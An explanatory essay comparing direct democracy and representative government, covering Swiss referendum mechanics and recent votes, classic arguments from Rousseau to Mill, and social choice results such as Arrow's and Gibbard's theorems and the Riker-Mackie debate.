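# Direct Democracy or Representative Government: Which Makes Better Collective Decisions?

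## What is being compared, and what would make a decision better?

Direct democracy and representative government are two ways for political equals to make decisions that bind them all. In a direct democracy, citizens themselves cast the binding vote on a policy, as those who attended the assembly did in ancient Athens. Under representative government, citizens elect people who decide policies for them, and nearly every modern state leaves almost all of its laws to an elected parliament. The argument over which makes better decisions goes back to Plato and Aristotle, who criticised the Athenian system for faction and instability, as Kübler (2024) recounts in *Citizen participation through direct legislation*. Much of the modern argument uses social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences or judgements combine into one decision.

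No country governs itself by popular vote alone. Switzerland comes closest, but even there parliament makes most of the law. According to Kübler, over the last decade citizens forced a vote on only about 5% of the acts parliament passed, and voters approved more than 70% of those. Two small cantons (the Swiss equivalent of states), Glarus and Appenzell Innerrhoden, still hold assemblies somewhat like the Athenian one, where citizens meet once a year and vote by a show of hands. So the practical comparison is mostly between a parliament whose decisions are final and a parliament that citizens can overrule.

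### Who may call a vote, and who writes the question

Switzerland's federal rules provide three ways to put a question to voters. A mandatory referendum takes place automatically whenever government and parliament want to amend the federal constitution or join a supranational organisation or a collective security pact. An optional referendum lets citizens challenge a newly passed ordinary law. Opponents have 100 days from the law's publication to collect 50,000 signatures. If they succeed, the law takes effect only if a majority of voters approves it.

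In a popular initiative, citizens write the proposal. A Swiss federal initiative must propose a change to the constitution, and Article 139 of the *Constitution fédérale* requires its backers to collect 100,000 signatures within 18 months. Parliament may recommend that voters reject it and may propose a rival text. The committee behind the initiative can then withdraw it, according to ch.ch's *Popular initiative*, an official guide for Swiss voters.

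Ordinary laws need only a simple majority of the votes cast. Constitutional changes, whoever proposes them, need a double majority, which means more than half of the votes nationwide and a majority of the votes in cantons that together count for at least 12 out of 23 (six of the 26 cantons count as half). Kübler describes the rule as protecting people in small cantons from the populous ones. It also means that a minority of the population can sometimes block a change that most voters want.

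The ballot of 29 November 2026 used all three devices. A rise in value-added tax to help pay for an extra monthly state pension required a constitutional amendment and therefore a mandatory referendum (Le News, *Switzerland to vote on four federal measures in November*, 2026). An alliance that included the Socialist Party and the Greens had forced an optional referendum on a law easing arms exports. The government and parliament opposed two popular initiatives, one against most fireworks and one on the taxation of married couples. Voters went against parliament on two measures, with 55.2% rejecting the tax rise and 59.8% and every canton accepting the fireworks initiative. They agreed with parliament on the other two, with 54.3% approving the arms law and 58.9% rejecting the initiative on married couples (Le News, *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise*, 2026).

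Swiss federal authorities cannot call a referendum whenever they choose, as presidents, cabinets or parliaments commonly can elsewhere. In 2025 Guinea's military junta called one to adopt its own draft constitution, and the official result was 89% in favour. Hungary's government held a consultation on Ukraine's membership of the European Union that had no legal basis and a result nobody could verify.

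*The World of Referendums*, by Labud, Koelewijn and colleagues (2026), includes both votes in its worldwide count for 2025. That year had 30 national votes, in nine countries and one territory, compared with a yearly average of 42.3 over the previous ten years. Labud and colleagues count initiatives as referendums, and class 14 of the 30 as votes called by a government or parliament. Their database holds more than 3,000 national votes since 1791. Kübler credits Switzerland with 625 of 1,372 national votes between 1900 and 2023, or nearly half. The Swiss government's tally, in admin.ch's *Popular votes*, had reached 330 trips to the ballot box since 1848 by the spring of 2026. Kübler's world total comes from the same database as the figure of 3,000, but looks too low for the difference in years to explain. The counting rules have probably changed, so "nearly half" is a rough figure. For the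 last decade, the sources agree that Switzerland held about a fifth of national votes.

It is open to dispute whether votes called from above belong in the comparison. Egger and Magni-Berton (2026), in *The Global State of Direct Democracy Report 2026*, leave them out, reserving the term "direct democracy" for institutions that give citizens a right to propose or veto laws and calling the rest plebiscites. That makes sense if the subject is power. The distinction is less clear-cut for the quality of decisions, since a voter with a yes-or-no question faces the same choice whoever called the vote. But the agenda setter, who chooses which options go to a vote and in what order, does change, and a government that picks both the question and the date will tend to pick ones that suit it.

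### The original claims

Jean-Jacques Rousseau made an uncompromising case for direct voting in *The Social Contract* (1762). In the chapter *Deputies or Representatives*, he argued that sovereignty lies in the general will, roughly the will that citizens share for their common good, and that nobody can will on another's behalf. He concluded that deputies are only stewards and that any law the people have not ratified in person is void. The English, he wrote, think they are free but are free only while they are electing their parliament.

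Rousseau's claim is narrower than it sounds. He thought that others could and should act for the people in executive matters, where they only apply the law. He also doubted that a people could keep its sovereign rights in modern conditions unless the city was very small. Earlier in the same book, he allowed that the people's silence may count as consent where they are free to object, so the Swiss optional referendum comes close to what he asked for. He expected deputies to sell their country sooner or later, but his main objection to them would hold even if they were honest and competent, because it concerns who is free and only indirectly who chooses well.

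James Madison defended the draft US Constitution in *Federalist 10* (1787) by looking first at the quality of decisions. He worried about factions, which he defined as groups of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by some passion or interest against the rights of others or the good of the whole community. He argued that nothing in a small direct democracy stops a majority faction. Elected bodies would "refine and enlarge the public views", he thought, because voters would pick people able to see the country's true interest. He conceded that schemers could instead win office and then betray the voters. He thought this was less likely in a large republic, because it has more good candidates and a large electorate is harder to fool.

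Madison also thought it obvious that a democracy, unlike a republic, could cover only a small territory. Egger and Magni-Berton reply that he was thinking of citizens assembling in a square. Signatures and ballot papers removed that limit, and Californians now vote on laws regularly, although their state has about ten times the population of the United States in Madison's time.

In 1774, Edmund Burke told the Bristol voters who had just elected him that a member of parliament owes them his judgement as well as his industry, and betrays them if he gives up that judgement to their opinion. By 1780 he had lost their support, and he withdrew from that year's election. John Stuart Mill, in *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), thought that the best government gives every citizen a share in it, and that in anything bigger than a small town, citizens must exercise that share by electing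 representatives. He thought voters should look for someone wiser than themselves and not demand pledges on how that person will vote, though they could reject a candidate who disagreed with them on fundamentals.

Burke and Mill were describing what political scientists now call a trustee, a representative who votes for what he or she judges best. A delegate instead votes as the constituents would. Trustees and delegates vote differently only when the representative disagrees with the constituents. On obscure questions, constituents have no opinion for a delegate to follow.

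A parliament of faithful delegates saves everyone else time, but it adds little judgement of its own because it tries to reproduce the result a referendum would have given. If elected bodies decide better than voters do, that will mostly be because some members act as trustees and use their own judgement, which can also lead them to decide worse.

### Five standards and one bridge

"Better" has at least five meanings in this debate, and even in a small case a decision can be better in one sense but not in another. For example, a town of 1,000 voters might lie on a river with no bridge, with 600 voters on the west bank near the hospital and 400 on the east bank who have to drive the long way round to reach it. A bridge would cost each voter 1,000 francs in tax. Over its lifetime it would be worth 4,000 francs to each voter in the east, a net gain of 3,000, and 500 francs to each voter in the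 west, a net loss of 500.

The status quo, the policy that stays in force unless a change wins approval, is to have no bridge. The preference profile, which lists how each member of the group ranks the options, has 600 people ranking "no bridge" above "bridge" and 400 ranking them the other way. Majority rule selects whichever of two options more voters prefer, so a referendum rejects the bridge 600 to 400. Suppose a council of trustees decides instead by adding up gains and losses. The east gains 1.2 million francs and the west loses 300,000, so the council builds the bridge.

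If the standard is that a decision should match what most people want, the referendum did better. Political scientists call this match congruence, and measure it by comparing policies with majority opinion. A popular vote does not guarantee congruence, because the people who vote may differ from those who don't. Labud and colleagues record turnouts in 2025 ranging from 13% in the Marshall Islands to an official but disputed 88% in Guinea. Some popular votes also require more than a simple majority. In August 2025 about 4.3 million Taiwanese voted to reopen a nuclear power plant and 1.5 million voted against, but the proposal failed because the rules required a yes from a quarter of all eligible voters. Such thresholds, and the Swiss double majority, favour the status quo.

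If the standard is welfare, the total of what people gain and lose, the council did better by 900,000 francs. This assumes that the councillors added up the gains and losses, and did not build to give a relative the contract. It also assumes that a franc matters as much to one person as to another, which is doubtful if the people on one bank are rich and those on the other are poor.

A different sort of test is whether a decision gets the facts right. Suppose the whole town wants a bridge and has to choose between two sites, only one of which has rock firm enough for the piers. People's preferences don't affect where the rock is, so a vote pools their guesses about it. Nine councillors with a geologist's report may well guess right, but so may a thousand people who have watched the river all their lives, and it's not obvious in advance which group is more likely to be right.

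The referendum is the more equal procedure, because it gives every voter the same share in the final decision, while the council gives nine people a far larger share than anyone else. But the referendum's outcome leaves 400 people far from a hospital because they live on the less populous bank, and they can expect to lose the next vote of this kind as well. It is hard to call that equal concern for everyone, although the west could answer that it would be paying for a bridge it hardly uses.

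Another criterion is whether the decision lasts. The council is building the bridge against the wishes of 600 voters, who can replace it at the next election and stop the work before the bridge is finished. The referendum's no is probably safer, but popular votes don't guarantee consistency either. In March 2024 Swiss voters approved the extra pension payment, which will initially cost more than 4 billion francs a year. In November 2026, Le News reports, they rejected the tax that was to cover part of it, so the payment goes ahead and parliament has to find the money. On the same day, though, they upheld the individual taxation of spouses they had approved that March by rejecting an initiative to reverse it.

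In the town, the referendum does better on majority opinion and probably on durability, the council does better on welfare, and the other two standards could favor either. The council's advantage on welfare also depends on its members acting as trustees. If the town were divided into ten wards of 100 voters, six of them in the west, and each ward elected a delegate, the council would vote six to four against the bridge, the same result as the referendum, and would no longer do better on welfare.

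The welfare standard is much harder to apply than the majority standard because the preference profile leaves out how much each person would gain or lose. It shows that 600 people prefer no bridge, but not that they would lose 500 francs each while the others would gain 3,000 each. Ballots don't record those amounts, and people who know that a council will act on the amounts they report have a reason to exaggerate. Partly for that reason, much of social choice theory uses only rankings, including the impossibility theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

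## What does Arrow's impossibility theorem prove about voting?

A group can choose between two options by majority vote. With three, majority voting can produce a cycle in which each option loses to another, as the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785. Suppose the town on the river has only three voters, who must choose between building a bridge, running a ferry and doing nothing.

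| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | bridge | ferry | nothing |
| Bruno | ferry | nothing | bridge |
| Carla | nothing | bridge | ferry |

All three rankings are sensible. Anna wants the best crossing she can get. Bruno wants a crossing but thinks a bridge is too expensive. Carla would rather keep her money, but if the town is going to spend anything, she wants a bridge that will last rather than a ferry, which she thinks would be a waste.

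Anna and Carla prefer the bridge to the ferry, so the bridge beats the ferry two to one. Anna and Bruno prefer the ferry to doing nothing, so the ferry beats doing nothing. But Bruno and Carla prefer doing nothing to the bridge. This majority cycle leaves the town without a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in head-to-head votes. Whatever the town chooses, two of its three voters would prefer the same alternative.

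Most sets of rankings don't produce a cycle. If three voters each rank three options, there are 216 possible sets of rankings, and 12 of them (1 in 18) produce a cycle. Real voters don't choose their rankings at random, so the actual rate may be higher or lower.

Condorcet and his successors mostly studied how particular voting methods behaved. Arrow instead listed properties that a good method should have and asked which methods have them all.

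### Arrow's five conditions

Arrow studied the social welfare function, a rule that turns every preference profile into one ranking for the group. The notation x ≻ᵢ y means that voter i strictly prefers x to y, and x ≿ᵢ y means that voter i likes x at least as much as y. Without the subscript, the same signs describe the group ranking.

| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Any preferences allowed | The rule gives a result however the voters rank the options. | The rule covers every profile of complete, transitive rankings. |
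| Pareto | If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group ranking. | If x ≻ᵢ y for every i, then x ≻ y. |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the voters rank those two. | If every voter orders x and y the same way in two profiles, the group ranking orders x and y the same way in both. |
| No dictator | Nobody's strict preferences prevail in every case. | There is no voter d such that, for all x and y and in every profile, x ≻_d y implies x ≻ y. |
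| Complete and transitive result | The group ranking compares every pair and never runs in a circle. | For all x, y and z: x ≿ y or y ≿ x; and if x ≿ y and y ≿ z, then x ≿ z. |

Arrow proved that if there are at least three options and at least two voters, no rule meets all five conditions. Majority voting on each pair of options meets the first four but breaks the last when majority preferences form a cycle. A rule that always copies Anna's ranking meets every condition except the ban on dictators.

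The table gives the modern version. Arrow's article *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare*, published a year before his book, instead uses two weaker-looking conditions that imply the Pareto condition. The first is that an option never drops in the group ranking because voters come to like it more. The second is that no group ranking is fixed in advance regardless of what voters think. Arrow described all his conditions as value judgments that people could question.

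"Dictator" is a technical term in Arrow's theorem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the example of a committee member who adopts the opinions of whoever sits nearest. On a committee of three he is always in the majority, so he meets the definition although he has no influence. This can happen only because his habit limits which combinations of preferences can occur. If voters may hold any preferences, a dictator gets his way even when everyone else disagrees.

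### Why the conditions conflict

The shortest proofs take a voting rule that meets the other four conditions and identify a voter who is its dictator. The proof below follows Geanakoplos (2005), *Three brief proofs of Arrow's Impossibility Theorem*, and works for any number of voters.

If every voter ranks the bridge either first or last, the group ranking must also put the bridge first or last, even if the voters split evenly. Otherwise the bridge would be in the middle, say with ferry ≿ bridge and bridge ≿ nothing. Suppose every voter then moves "nothing" above the ferry. The bridge is at one end of everyone's ranking, so this changes nobody's preference between the bridge and either of the others. By independence, the group ranking still has ferry ≿ bridge ≿ nothing, and by transitivity ferry ≿ nothing. But everyone now ranks "nothing" above the ferry, so the Pareto condition requires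 nothing ≻ ferry, which contradicts ferry ≿ nothing.

Next, suppose every voter ranks the bridge last. By the Pareto condition, the group ranking has it last too. Now the voters move the bridge from last place to first, one at a time, in the order of the electoral roll. When all of them have done so, the group ranking must have it first. Some voter, whom we'll call Petra, is therefore the first whose change moves the bridge out of last place in the group ranking. Since it can't land in the middle, it goes straight to first.

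Petra dictates the choice between the ferry and doing nothing. Suppose she ranks the ferry first, the bridge second and doing nothing last. Voters above her on the roll rank the bridge first, voters below her rank it last, and all of them may rank the ferry and doing nothing in either order. Everyone's preference between the ferry and the bridge is the same as just before Petra's move, when the group ranked the bridge last, so the group ranks the ferry above the bridge. Everyone's preference between the bridge and doing nothing is the same as just after her move, when the group ranked the bridge first, so the group ranks the bridge above doing nothing. By transitivity, the group ranks the ferry above doing nothing, even if every other voter disagrees. By independence, the position of the bridge doesn't affect this comparison, so the group ranks the ferry above doing nothing whenever Petra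 does. The same argument with the two options swapped shows that the group ranks doing nothing above the ferry whenever she does.

Petra also dictates comparisons involving the bridge. Repeating the argument with the ferry moving up the rankings shows that some voter dictates between the bridge and nothing. That voter must be Petra, because her original move changed the group's ranking of those two options, which would have been impossible if anyone else dictated it. The same reasoning shows that she dictates between the bridge and the ferry, so she dictates every comparison.

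The impossibility comes mainly from independence and transitivity. Independence requires the rule to rank each pair of options separately, while transitivity requires those separate rankings to form a consistent order. Only following a single person's ranking can guarantee that consistency.

For three voters and three options, one can check the theorem by hand. In *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, D'Antoni (2024) counted more than 10¹⁶⁸ ways of assigning a group ranking to every profile without ties. The Pareto condition, independence and some simple consequences of consistency leave only eight. Three of these copy one voter. The other five are majority rule, a rule that sides with the minority unless everyone agrees, and three rules that do the opposite of what one voter wants unless everyone agrees. For each of these five, D'Antoni found a profile that produces a cycle, which for majority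 rule is a profile like that of Anna, Bruno and Carla.

Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, extended D'Antoni's method to rankings with ties. They proved the stronger result that, however many options there are, any rule that meets the first four conditions has some profile for which the cycle includes every option, leaving none in first place. Arrow himself stressed that some preferences would produce the paradox, but that it need not occur.

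### The same cycle in a parliament

The proof doesn't depend on who the voters are. Anna, Bruno and Carla could be three parties that hold 36, 33 and 31 of the 100 seats in a parliament, each voting as a bloc. Any two parties form a majority, so the bridge beats the ferry 67 to 33, the ferry beats building nothing 69 to 31, and building nothing beats the bridge 64 to 36.

Parliaments often choose among several options by voting on two and then putting the winner against the next. If this parliament starts with the ferry against nothing, the ferry wins and then loses to the bridge. If it starts with the bridge against nothing, the ferry wins in the end. If it starts with the bridge against the ferry, it ends up doing nothing. The option that enters last wins each time, which gives whoever sets the order of voting a good deal of power.

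Arrow noted that deliberative bodies essentially decide in this way, and he thought the US Congress had recently provided a pure case of the paradox. It had been considering three options for federal aid to education: no aid, aid to public schools only, and aid to both public and church schools. A member could easily have wanted aid for both kinds of school but preferred no aid to aid for public schools only.

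A party with 51 seats would end the cycle, because the parliament's ranking would always be that party's ranking. But the party would then be a dictator in Arrow's sense. Its members would also have to agree on a ranking, and if they did so by majority vote, they could produce a cycle too.

Changing the electoral system wouldn't remove the problem. Arrow wrote that his theorem covers plurality voting and proportional representation, "no matter how complicated". Electing representatives who then make laws is also a way of turning many citizens' rankings into one decision. The theorem therefore applies to representative government as well as to direct democracy, although the political scientist William Riker later made it central to his case against the idea of a popular will.

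### Voting against one's own ranking

Bruno's party can do better than it did in the first of those votes by voting against its favourite, the ferry. Parliament started with the ferry against building nothing. The ferry won, then lost to the bridge, the party's last choice. If the party instead votes for building nothing in the first round, that option wins and then beats the bridge, so the party gets its second choice.

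Allan Gibbard, a philosopher, and Mark Satterthwaite, an economist, independently proved that almost any voting rule can give a voter a reason to misreport his or her preferences. Their theorem covers rules that always pick a single winner, leave nothing to chance and allow at least three options to win. Under every such rule, either there is a dictator, whose favourite among the possible winners always wins, or there is some combination of voters' preferences in which a voter can get a better result by misreporting.

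Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved a more general result that does not require voters to submit rankings, so it also covers ballots with points or grades and procedures with several rounds. Outside trivial cases, no such system gives every voter a way to vote that is best whatever the others do. Satterthwaite's *Strategy-proofness and Arrow's conditions* (1975) connected the result to Arrow's theorem. One way to show the connection is to build a group ranking from a rule that nobody can manipulate. To compare two options, every voter moves both to the top of the ballot, keeping them in their own order, and the winner is ranked higher. This group ranking meets Arrow's other conditions, so it has a dictator, and so does the original rule.

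The theorem shows that some combination of preferences gives a voter an opportunity to gain by misreporting, but not that voters will often notice it. Three party leaders who know each other's positions can work out how to vote, as Bruno's party did. A single voter among millions rarely knows how the others will vote and has little chance of changing the result, so misreporting is probably more of a problem in parliaments than in popular votes.

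### Two options

Neither theorem applies to a yes-or-no referendum, since a cycle needs at least three options and a voter who prefers yes can't gain by voting no. The mathematician Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two options that treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and is responsive, meaning that if the options are tied and one voter moves towards one of them, that option wins.

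The proof is short. If the rule treats all voters alike, only the number of votes on each side can matter. If the numbers are equal, swapping the options' names leaves the count unchanged, so a rule that treats the options alike must declare a tie. If the rule is also responsive, a side that gains a voter from a tie wins and keeps winning as it gains more, so the rule must be majority rule.

Many referendums violate May's conditions by design. The Swiss double majority and Taiwan's approval threshold both favour the status quo, and the double majority also gives a vote in a small canton more weight than one in a large canton.

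The larger problem with limiting a vote to two options is that someone has to choose them. If the town's three voters decide between the bridge and nothing, they choose nothing. If they decide between the ferry and nothing, they choose the ferry, but a later vote could replace it with the bridge and another could scrap the bridge. Each result has majority support. This way around the theorem is also unavailable when a Swiss initiative goes to the ballot with parliament's rival text, because there are then three options, counting the status quo.

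### Options on a line

Carla's ranking causes the cycle. In order of cost, the options are doing nothing, the ferry and the bridge. Anna likes the options better the more they cost, Bruno likes the middle one best, and Carla likes both ends better than the middle. If Carla ranked the ferry above the bridge, the ferry would beat the bridge with her vote and Bruno's, and would beat doing nothing with Anna's and Bruno's.

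All three voters would then have single-peaked preferences, meaning that the options lie on one line and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that with an odd number of such voters, majority voting never produces a cycle. The Condorcet winner is the favourite of the median voter, who has no more than half the voters on either side.

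Consider five voters who want to spend 0, 100, 300, 400 and 900 thousand francs a year on river crossings. The median is 300. Against any lower figure, it has the votes of the median voter and the two who want more. Against any higher figure, it has the votes of the median voter and the two who want less. Exaggeration doesn't help either, at least if the rule is simply to adopt the median figure. The voter who wants 900 could ask for 5,000 and the median would still be 300. (With an even number of voters, ties can still make the group ranking inconsistent. Adding one fixed, single-peaked ballot, which theorists call a phantom voter, solves that.)

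The case for majority rule is strong where cycles can't occur. Dasgupta and Maskin (2020), in *Strategy-Proofness, IIA, and Majority Rule*, proved that it is the only voting rule with six properties: voters can't gain by misreporting their preferences, the rule meets the Pareto and independence conditions, it treats voters alike, it treats options alike, and it gives a clear winner. By Gibbard's theorem, no rule can have all six if there are three or more possible winners and voters may rank them in any way, so the result matters for questions on which voters' preferences are more limited.

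This solution requires voters to actually have single-peaked preferences. Rearranging the options won't always help. In the original cycle, each option is somebody's last choice, but a voter with single-peaked preferences never ranks the middle of three options last. So no order of the options makes every voter's preferences single-peaked, as Morreau (2014) also points out in *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*.

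The assumption is plausible when the question is how much to spend or how strict a rule should be, and discussion may help voters see a question in those terms. It fails when the question is who gets the money. If three districts divide a fixed sum and each cares only about its own share, two of them can replace any division by voting to take the third district's share and split it between them, so there is no Condorcet winner. Arrow thought the problem he identified was especially likely when people judge policies only by what they personally receive.

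The median voter's favourite can also do badly by the welfare standard, as it did in the original bridge vote, where the median voter lived on the west bank.

### Weaker consistency or weaker independence

The economist James Buchanan objected in 1954 that consistency is a feature of an individual's choices and there is no reason to expect it of a group. Arrow replied in the second edition of his book that consistency matters because it makes the final choice independent of the path taken to reach it. Without consistency, as in the three-party parliament, the result can depend on the order of the votes.

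One compromise is to require transitivity only for strict preferences, so the group may be indifferent between x and y and between y and z but still prefer x to z. This allows some rules without a dictator, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gibbard showed that they are all oligarchies. In an oligarchy, the group prefers one option to another if every member of some fixed set of people does, and any member of that set can block the preference. If the set includes everybody, a single objector can stop the group from preferring a change.

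Giving up independence looks more attractive because it allows familiar methods such as the Borda count. With four options, each voter gives four points to a first choice, three to a second, two to a third and one to a last. In the encyclopedia's example, two of three voters put B first and A second, and the other puts A first and B second, so B wins by 11 points to 10. If the third voter moves B to last place, B's total falls to 9 and A wins. No voter has changed whether they rank A above B, so the method violates independence, and the third voter has gained by misreporting their preferences. Borda reportedly replied to the objection about misreporting that he intended his scheme for honest people.

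The political scientist Gerry Mackie defended using voters' opinions of other candidates to rank a given pair. In the 2000 US presidential election, the independence condition would require the ranking of Al Gore and George W. Bush to ignore what voters thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot and hardly irrelevant. A voter who ranks Nader between Gore and Bush may also care more about the difference between them than one who ranks them next to each other. But a voter who cares little about that difference can submit the same ballot.

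### Ratings

Voters could state directly on the ballot how strongly they feel. Suppose Anna, Bruno and Carla grade each option on a five-step scale, and the group ranks the options by their median grades.

| Voter | Bridge | Ferry | Nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | excellent | good | terrible |
| Bruno | terrible | excellent | poor |
| Carla | acceptable | terrible | excellent |
| Median | acceptable | good | poor |

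The voters' rankings are unchanged and still produce a majority cycle, but the median grades put the ferry first, the bridge second and doing nothing last. Median grades cannot form a cycle because they all lie on one scale. No voter is a dictator, and the comparison of any two options depends only on the grades for those two. With an odd number of voters, this method meets all five of Arrow's conditions if they are restated in terms of grades instead of rankings.

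The proof of the theorem fails at Petra's ranking of the ferry, the bridge and building nothing if voters grade the options instead of ranking them. That step requires one ballot that matches how she compared the ferry and the bridge just before she moved the bridge, and how she compared the bridge and building nothing just after. A single ranking can match both. With grades, she would have to give the bridge both its low grade from before the move and its high grade from after it, which she can't do on one ballot.

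This requires the voters' grades to mean roughly the same thing. If Anna marked more harshly and called the ferry poor instead of good, her ranking would stay the same, but the ferry's median would fall to poor and the bridge would win. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a voting method based on median grades, therefore insist that voters need a common language of grades. If voters' standards can differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a close relative of Arrow's theorem applies again. The economist Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility remains even with numerical measures of how much each person values each option, unless one can compare those measures between people. The councillors who added up francs for the bridge got round Arrow's theorem by assuming that a franc matters equally to everyone.

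Arrow had excluded such comparisons because he thought they had no meaning. In a 2012 interview, he accepted that rating options as good or bad was a different way of voting, which his theorem did not cover. Gibbard's theorem does cover it. Anna prefers the bridge, so she has a reason to rate the ferry poor even if she thinks it is good, and nobody counting the ballots could tell whether she had high standards or was trying to get her bridge.

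## Does the theorem favour representative government over referendums?

Riker thought the theorem favoured representative government. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that voters can sensibly throw a government out but can't sensibly tell it what to do. He preferred what he called liberalism, which asks only that voters be able to remove officials, to "populism", the view that what the people want ought to be policy and that people are free when their wishes are law. Mackie objects in *Democracy Defended* (2003) that what Riker calls populism is what almost everyone means by democracy.

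The political scientist Keith Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, sets out Riker's reasoning, which runs roughly as follows:

1. The same preferences can produce different winners under different voting rules. Arrow's theorem shows that every rule has some defect, so nobody can prove that one of those winners is the people's true choice.
2. Majority preferences may form a cycle, and then the result depends on which options come to a vote and in what order.
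3. Voters can misreport their preferences and agenda setters can pick the options, and the ballots don't show whether either has happened.
4. A result therefore can't reveal a popular will, and the ideal of turning that will into law is empty.
5. Elections still let voters remove officials, and the fear of removal restrains officials. This doesn't require a popular will, so it is all that democracy should promise.

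Riker described the democracy that remains as "an intermittent, sometimes random, even perverse, popular veto". He also opposed proposals to let citizens hear a debate and then vote on laws by pushing a button, as Ingham (2013) recounts in *Social choice theory, populism, and popular control*.

### Steering a series of votes

Riker relied heavily on work that Richard McKelvey and Norman Schofield published in the 1970s about options that differ in more than one way. Black's median-voter result covers only options that can be placed along a single line, such as the size of one budget. When voters must set two budgets together, usually no option beats every other in a majority vote.

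Suppose three councillors, Dora, Emil and Franz, decide how much their town spends each year on river crossings and on schools. Dora wants 100,000 francs for each. Emil wants 200,000 for crossings and 100,000 for schools. Franz wants 150,000 for crossings and 200,000 for schools. Each prefers whichever package is closer to their ideal, measured in a straight line on a graph with crossings on one axis and schools on the other. The town now spends 150,000 on crossings and 130,000 on schools. The chair, who has no vote but wants to close the schools, proposes three changes in turn. The council votes on each one against the package it last adopted.

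| Package, in thousands of francs | Dora's distance | Emil's distance | Franz's distance | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crossings 150, schools 130 (at the start) | 58 | 58 | 70 | |
| Crossings 110, schools 150 | 51 | 103 | 64 | Dora, Franz |
| Crossings 210, schools 200 | 149 | 100 | 60 | Emil, Franz |
| Crossings 200, schools 10 | 135 | 90 | 196 | Dora, Emil |

Each change wins two to one, and the schools end up with 10,000 francs. This outcome is further from all three councillors' ideals than the starting point was, so they would vote unanimously to go back. To keep this result, the chair has to close the meeting before anyone proposes that.

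McKelvey proved that if voters prefer packages closer to their own favourite and there is no Condorcet winner, some series of majority votes leads from any package to any other, however extreme. Schofield reached similar conclusions for a much wider range of preferences. Condorcet winners are also fragile when there are several dimensions. If five voters are positioned like the spots on a die showing five, the middle voter's favourite beats everything else, because any alternative is worse for the middle voter and for at least one voter in each diagonal pair. If one corner voter moves slightly to the side, some other package beats the middle voter's favourite. Ingham explains that wherever a Condorcet winner exists in several dimensions, an arbitrarily small change in preferences can remove it.

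The theorem proves that a damaging series of votes exists, but a council need not follow it. The chair's plan works only if the councillors consider nothing beyond the current vote. If Franz expects the last proposal, he can vote against the second one, even though it is the closest of the four packages to his ideal. The second proposal then fails, so the last one has to compete with 110,000 for crossings and 150,000 for schools, and Dora and Franz vote it down.

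Mackie (2009), in *The Reception of Social Choice Theory by Democratic Theory*, therefore sees strategic voting as useful. When voters look ahead, results tend to fall in what theorists call the uncovered set, which contains the options that can beat any other option either directly or through one intermediate vote. This set is usually a small region near the centre of opinion. Mackie cites work by William Bianco and colleagues, who found that it predicted 93% of the outcomes in a collection of older voting experiments. (In some of those experiments the set was quite large, which made the prediction easier.)

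### How common are cycles?

The rate of 1 in 18 for three voters and three options assumes that every ranking is equally likely. On the same assumption, the rate is 8.8% for a very large electorate, and about 25% if there are also five options. For many years, theorists estimated the frequency of cycles in this way, which made them look common. But real opinion leans one way or another, and a larger electorate makes the lean more reliable. Mackie points out that even a slight departure from equal chances makes cycles rarer as the number of voters grows. (The exception is a population whose leanings are themselves cyclical.)

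Mackie concludes that cycles among ordinary voters are absent or trivial. *On the empirical relevance of Condorcet's paradox* (Adrian Van Deemen, 2014) reviews studies of 265 elections and finds cycles in 25, about 9%. This is probably higher than the rate for elections in general, since researchers who find a cycle have more reason to publish than those who don't.

Ingham thinks Mackie overstates the case. Studies of real voters cover only a short list of candidates or policies, so they can't show whether cycles exist among the countless ways to divide a budget. Mackie also cites experiments in which committees settled on stable decisions as evidence against the theorems. But the experimenters had given participants preferences without a Condorcet winner to see what they would do. When preferences form a cycle, a majority would prefer something else to whatever the group decides, but the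 group may still stick to its decision.

Some theorists hope that discussion removes cycles by getting people to see a question along a single dimension. Cynthia Farrar and colleagues found that discussion moved participants in one experiment in that direction. Ingham replies that those participants already had a Condorcet winner before they talked, so the experiment couldn't test whether discussion removes cycles.

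Both sides can be right, because cycles are probably rare when a large electorate ranks a few candidates or policies, and common when a group divides money. Where opinion is spread around a centre, the options worth worrying about are mostly close together, so it matters little that some majority would prefer a slightly different budget. It matters much more when the question is who gets the money, and Mackie concedes that the uncovered set is then about as large as the whole range of voters' ideal outcomes.

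### Slavery and the election of 1860

Riker's best-known historical example is the conflict that led to the American Civil War. He argued that politicians who kept losing on economic questions raised the issue of slavery in the western territories to split the Democratic Party's winning coalition. This led to the presidential election of 1860, which Abraham Lincoln, who opposed slavery's expansion, won with about 40% of the popular vote. The Northern Democrat Stephen Douglas won 29%, the Southern Democrat John Breckinridge 18%, and John Bell, who campaigned on preserving the Union, 13%. Riker reconstructed how voters would have ranked all four and concluded that Lincoln would have lost to Douglas, or perhaps to Bell, under other voting methods. He also inferred that majorities preferred Douglas to Lincoln, Lincoln to Bell and Bell to Douglas.

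This cycle depends on guesses about how voters ranked the candidates they didn't vote for. If most of Breckinridge's and Bell's voters put Lincoln last, which is plausible because nearly all of them opposed his party's position on slavery, then Douglas beats Lincoln by up to 60 to 40. Lincoln beats Bell if slightly more than a third of Douglas's voters prefer Lincoln. Even if all of Breckinridge's voters prefer Bell to Douglas, Bell beats Douglas only if about half of Lincoln's voters do too, and nobody polled them. If most of them preferred Douglas, there was no cycle and Douglas was the Condorcet winner.

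Mackie rejects Riker's account of the Civil War and finds errors in almost all the other claims by political scientists to have found historical cycles. Dowding disagrees with Mackie on much of the theory but calls this historical work the finest part of Mackie's book. The claim that slavery was a manipulator's device is also weak because slavery had already divided Congress in 1820, over the admission of Missouri. Voters leaving a coalition because an issue they care about has come up isn't evidence that their votes are meaningless.

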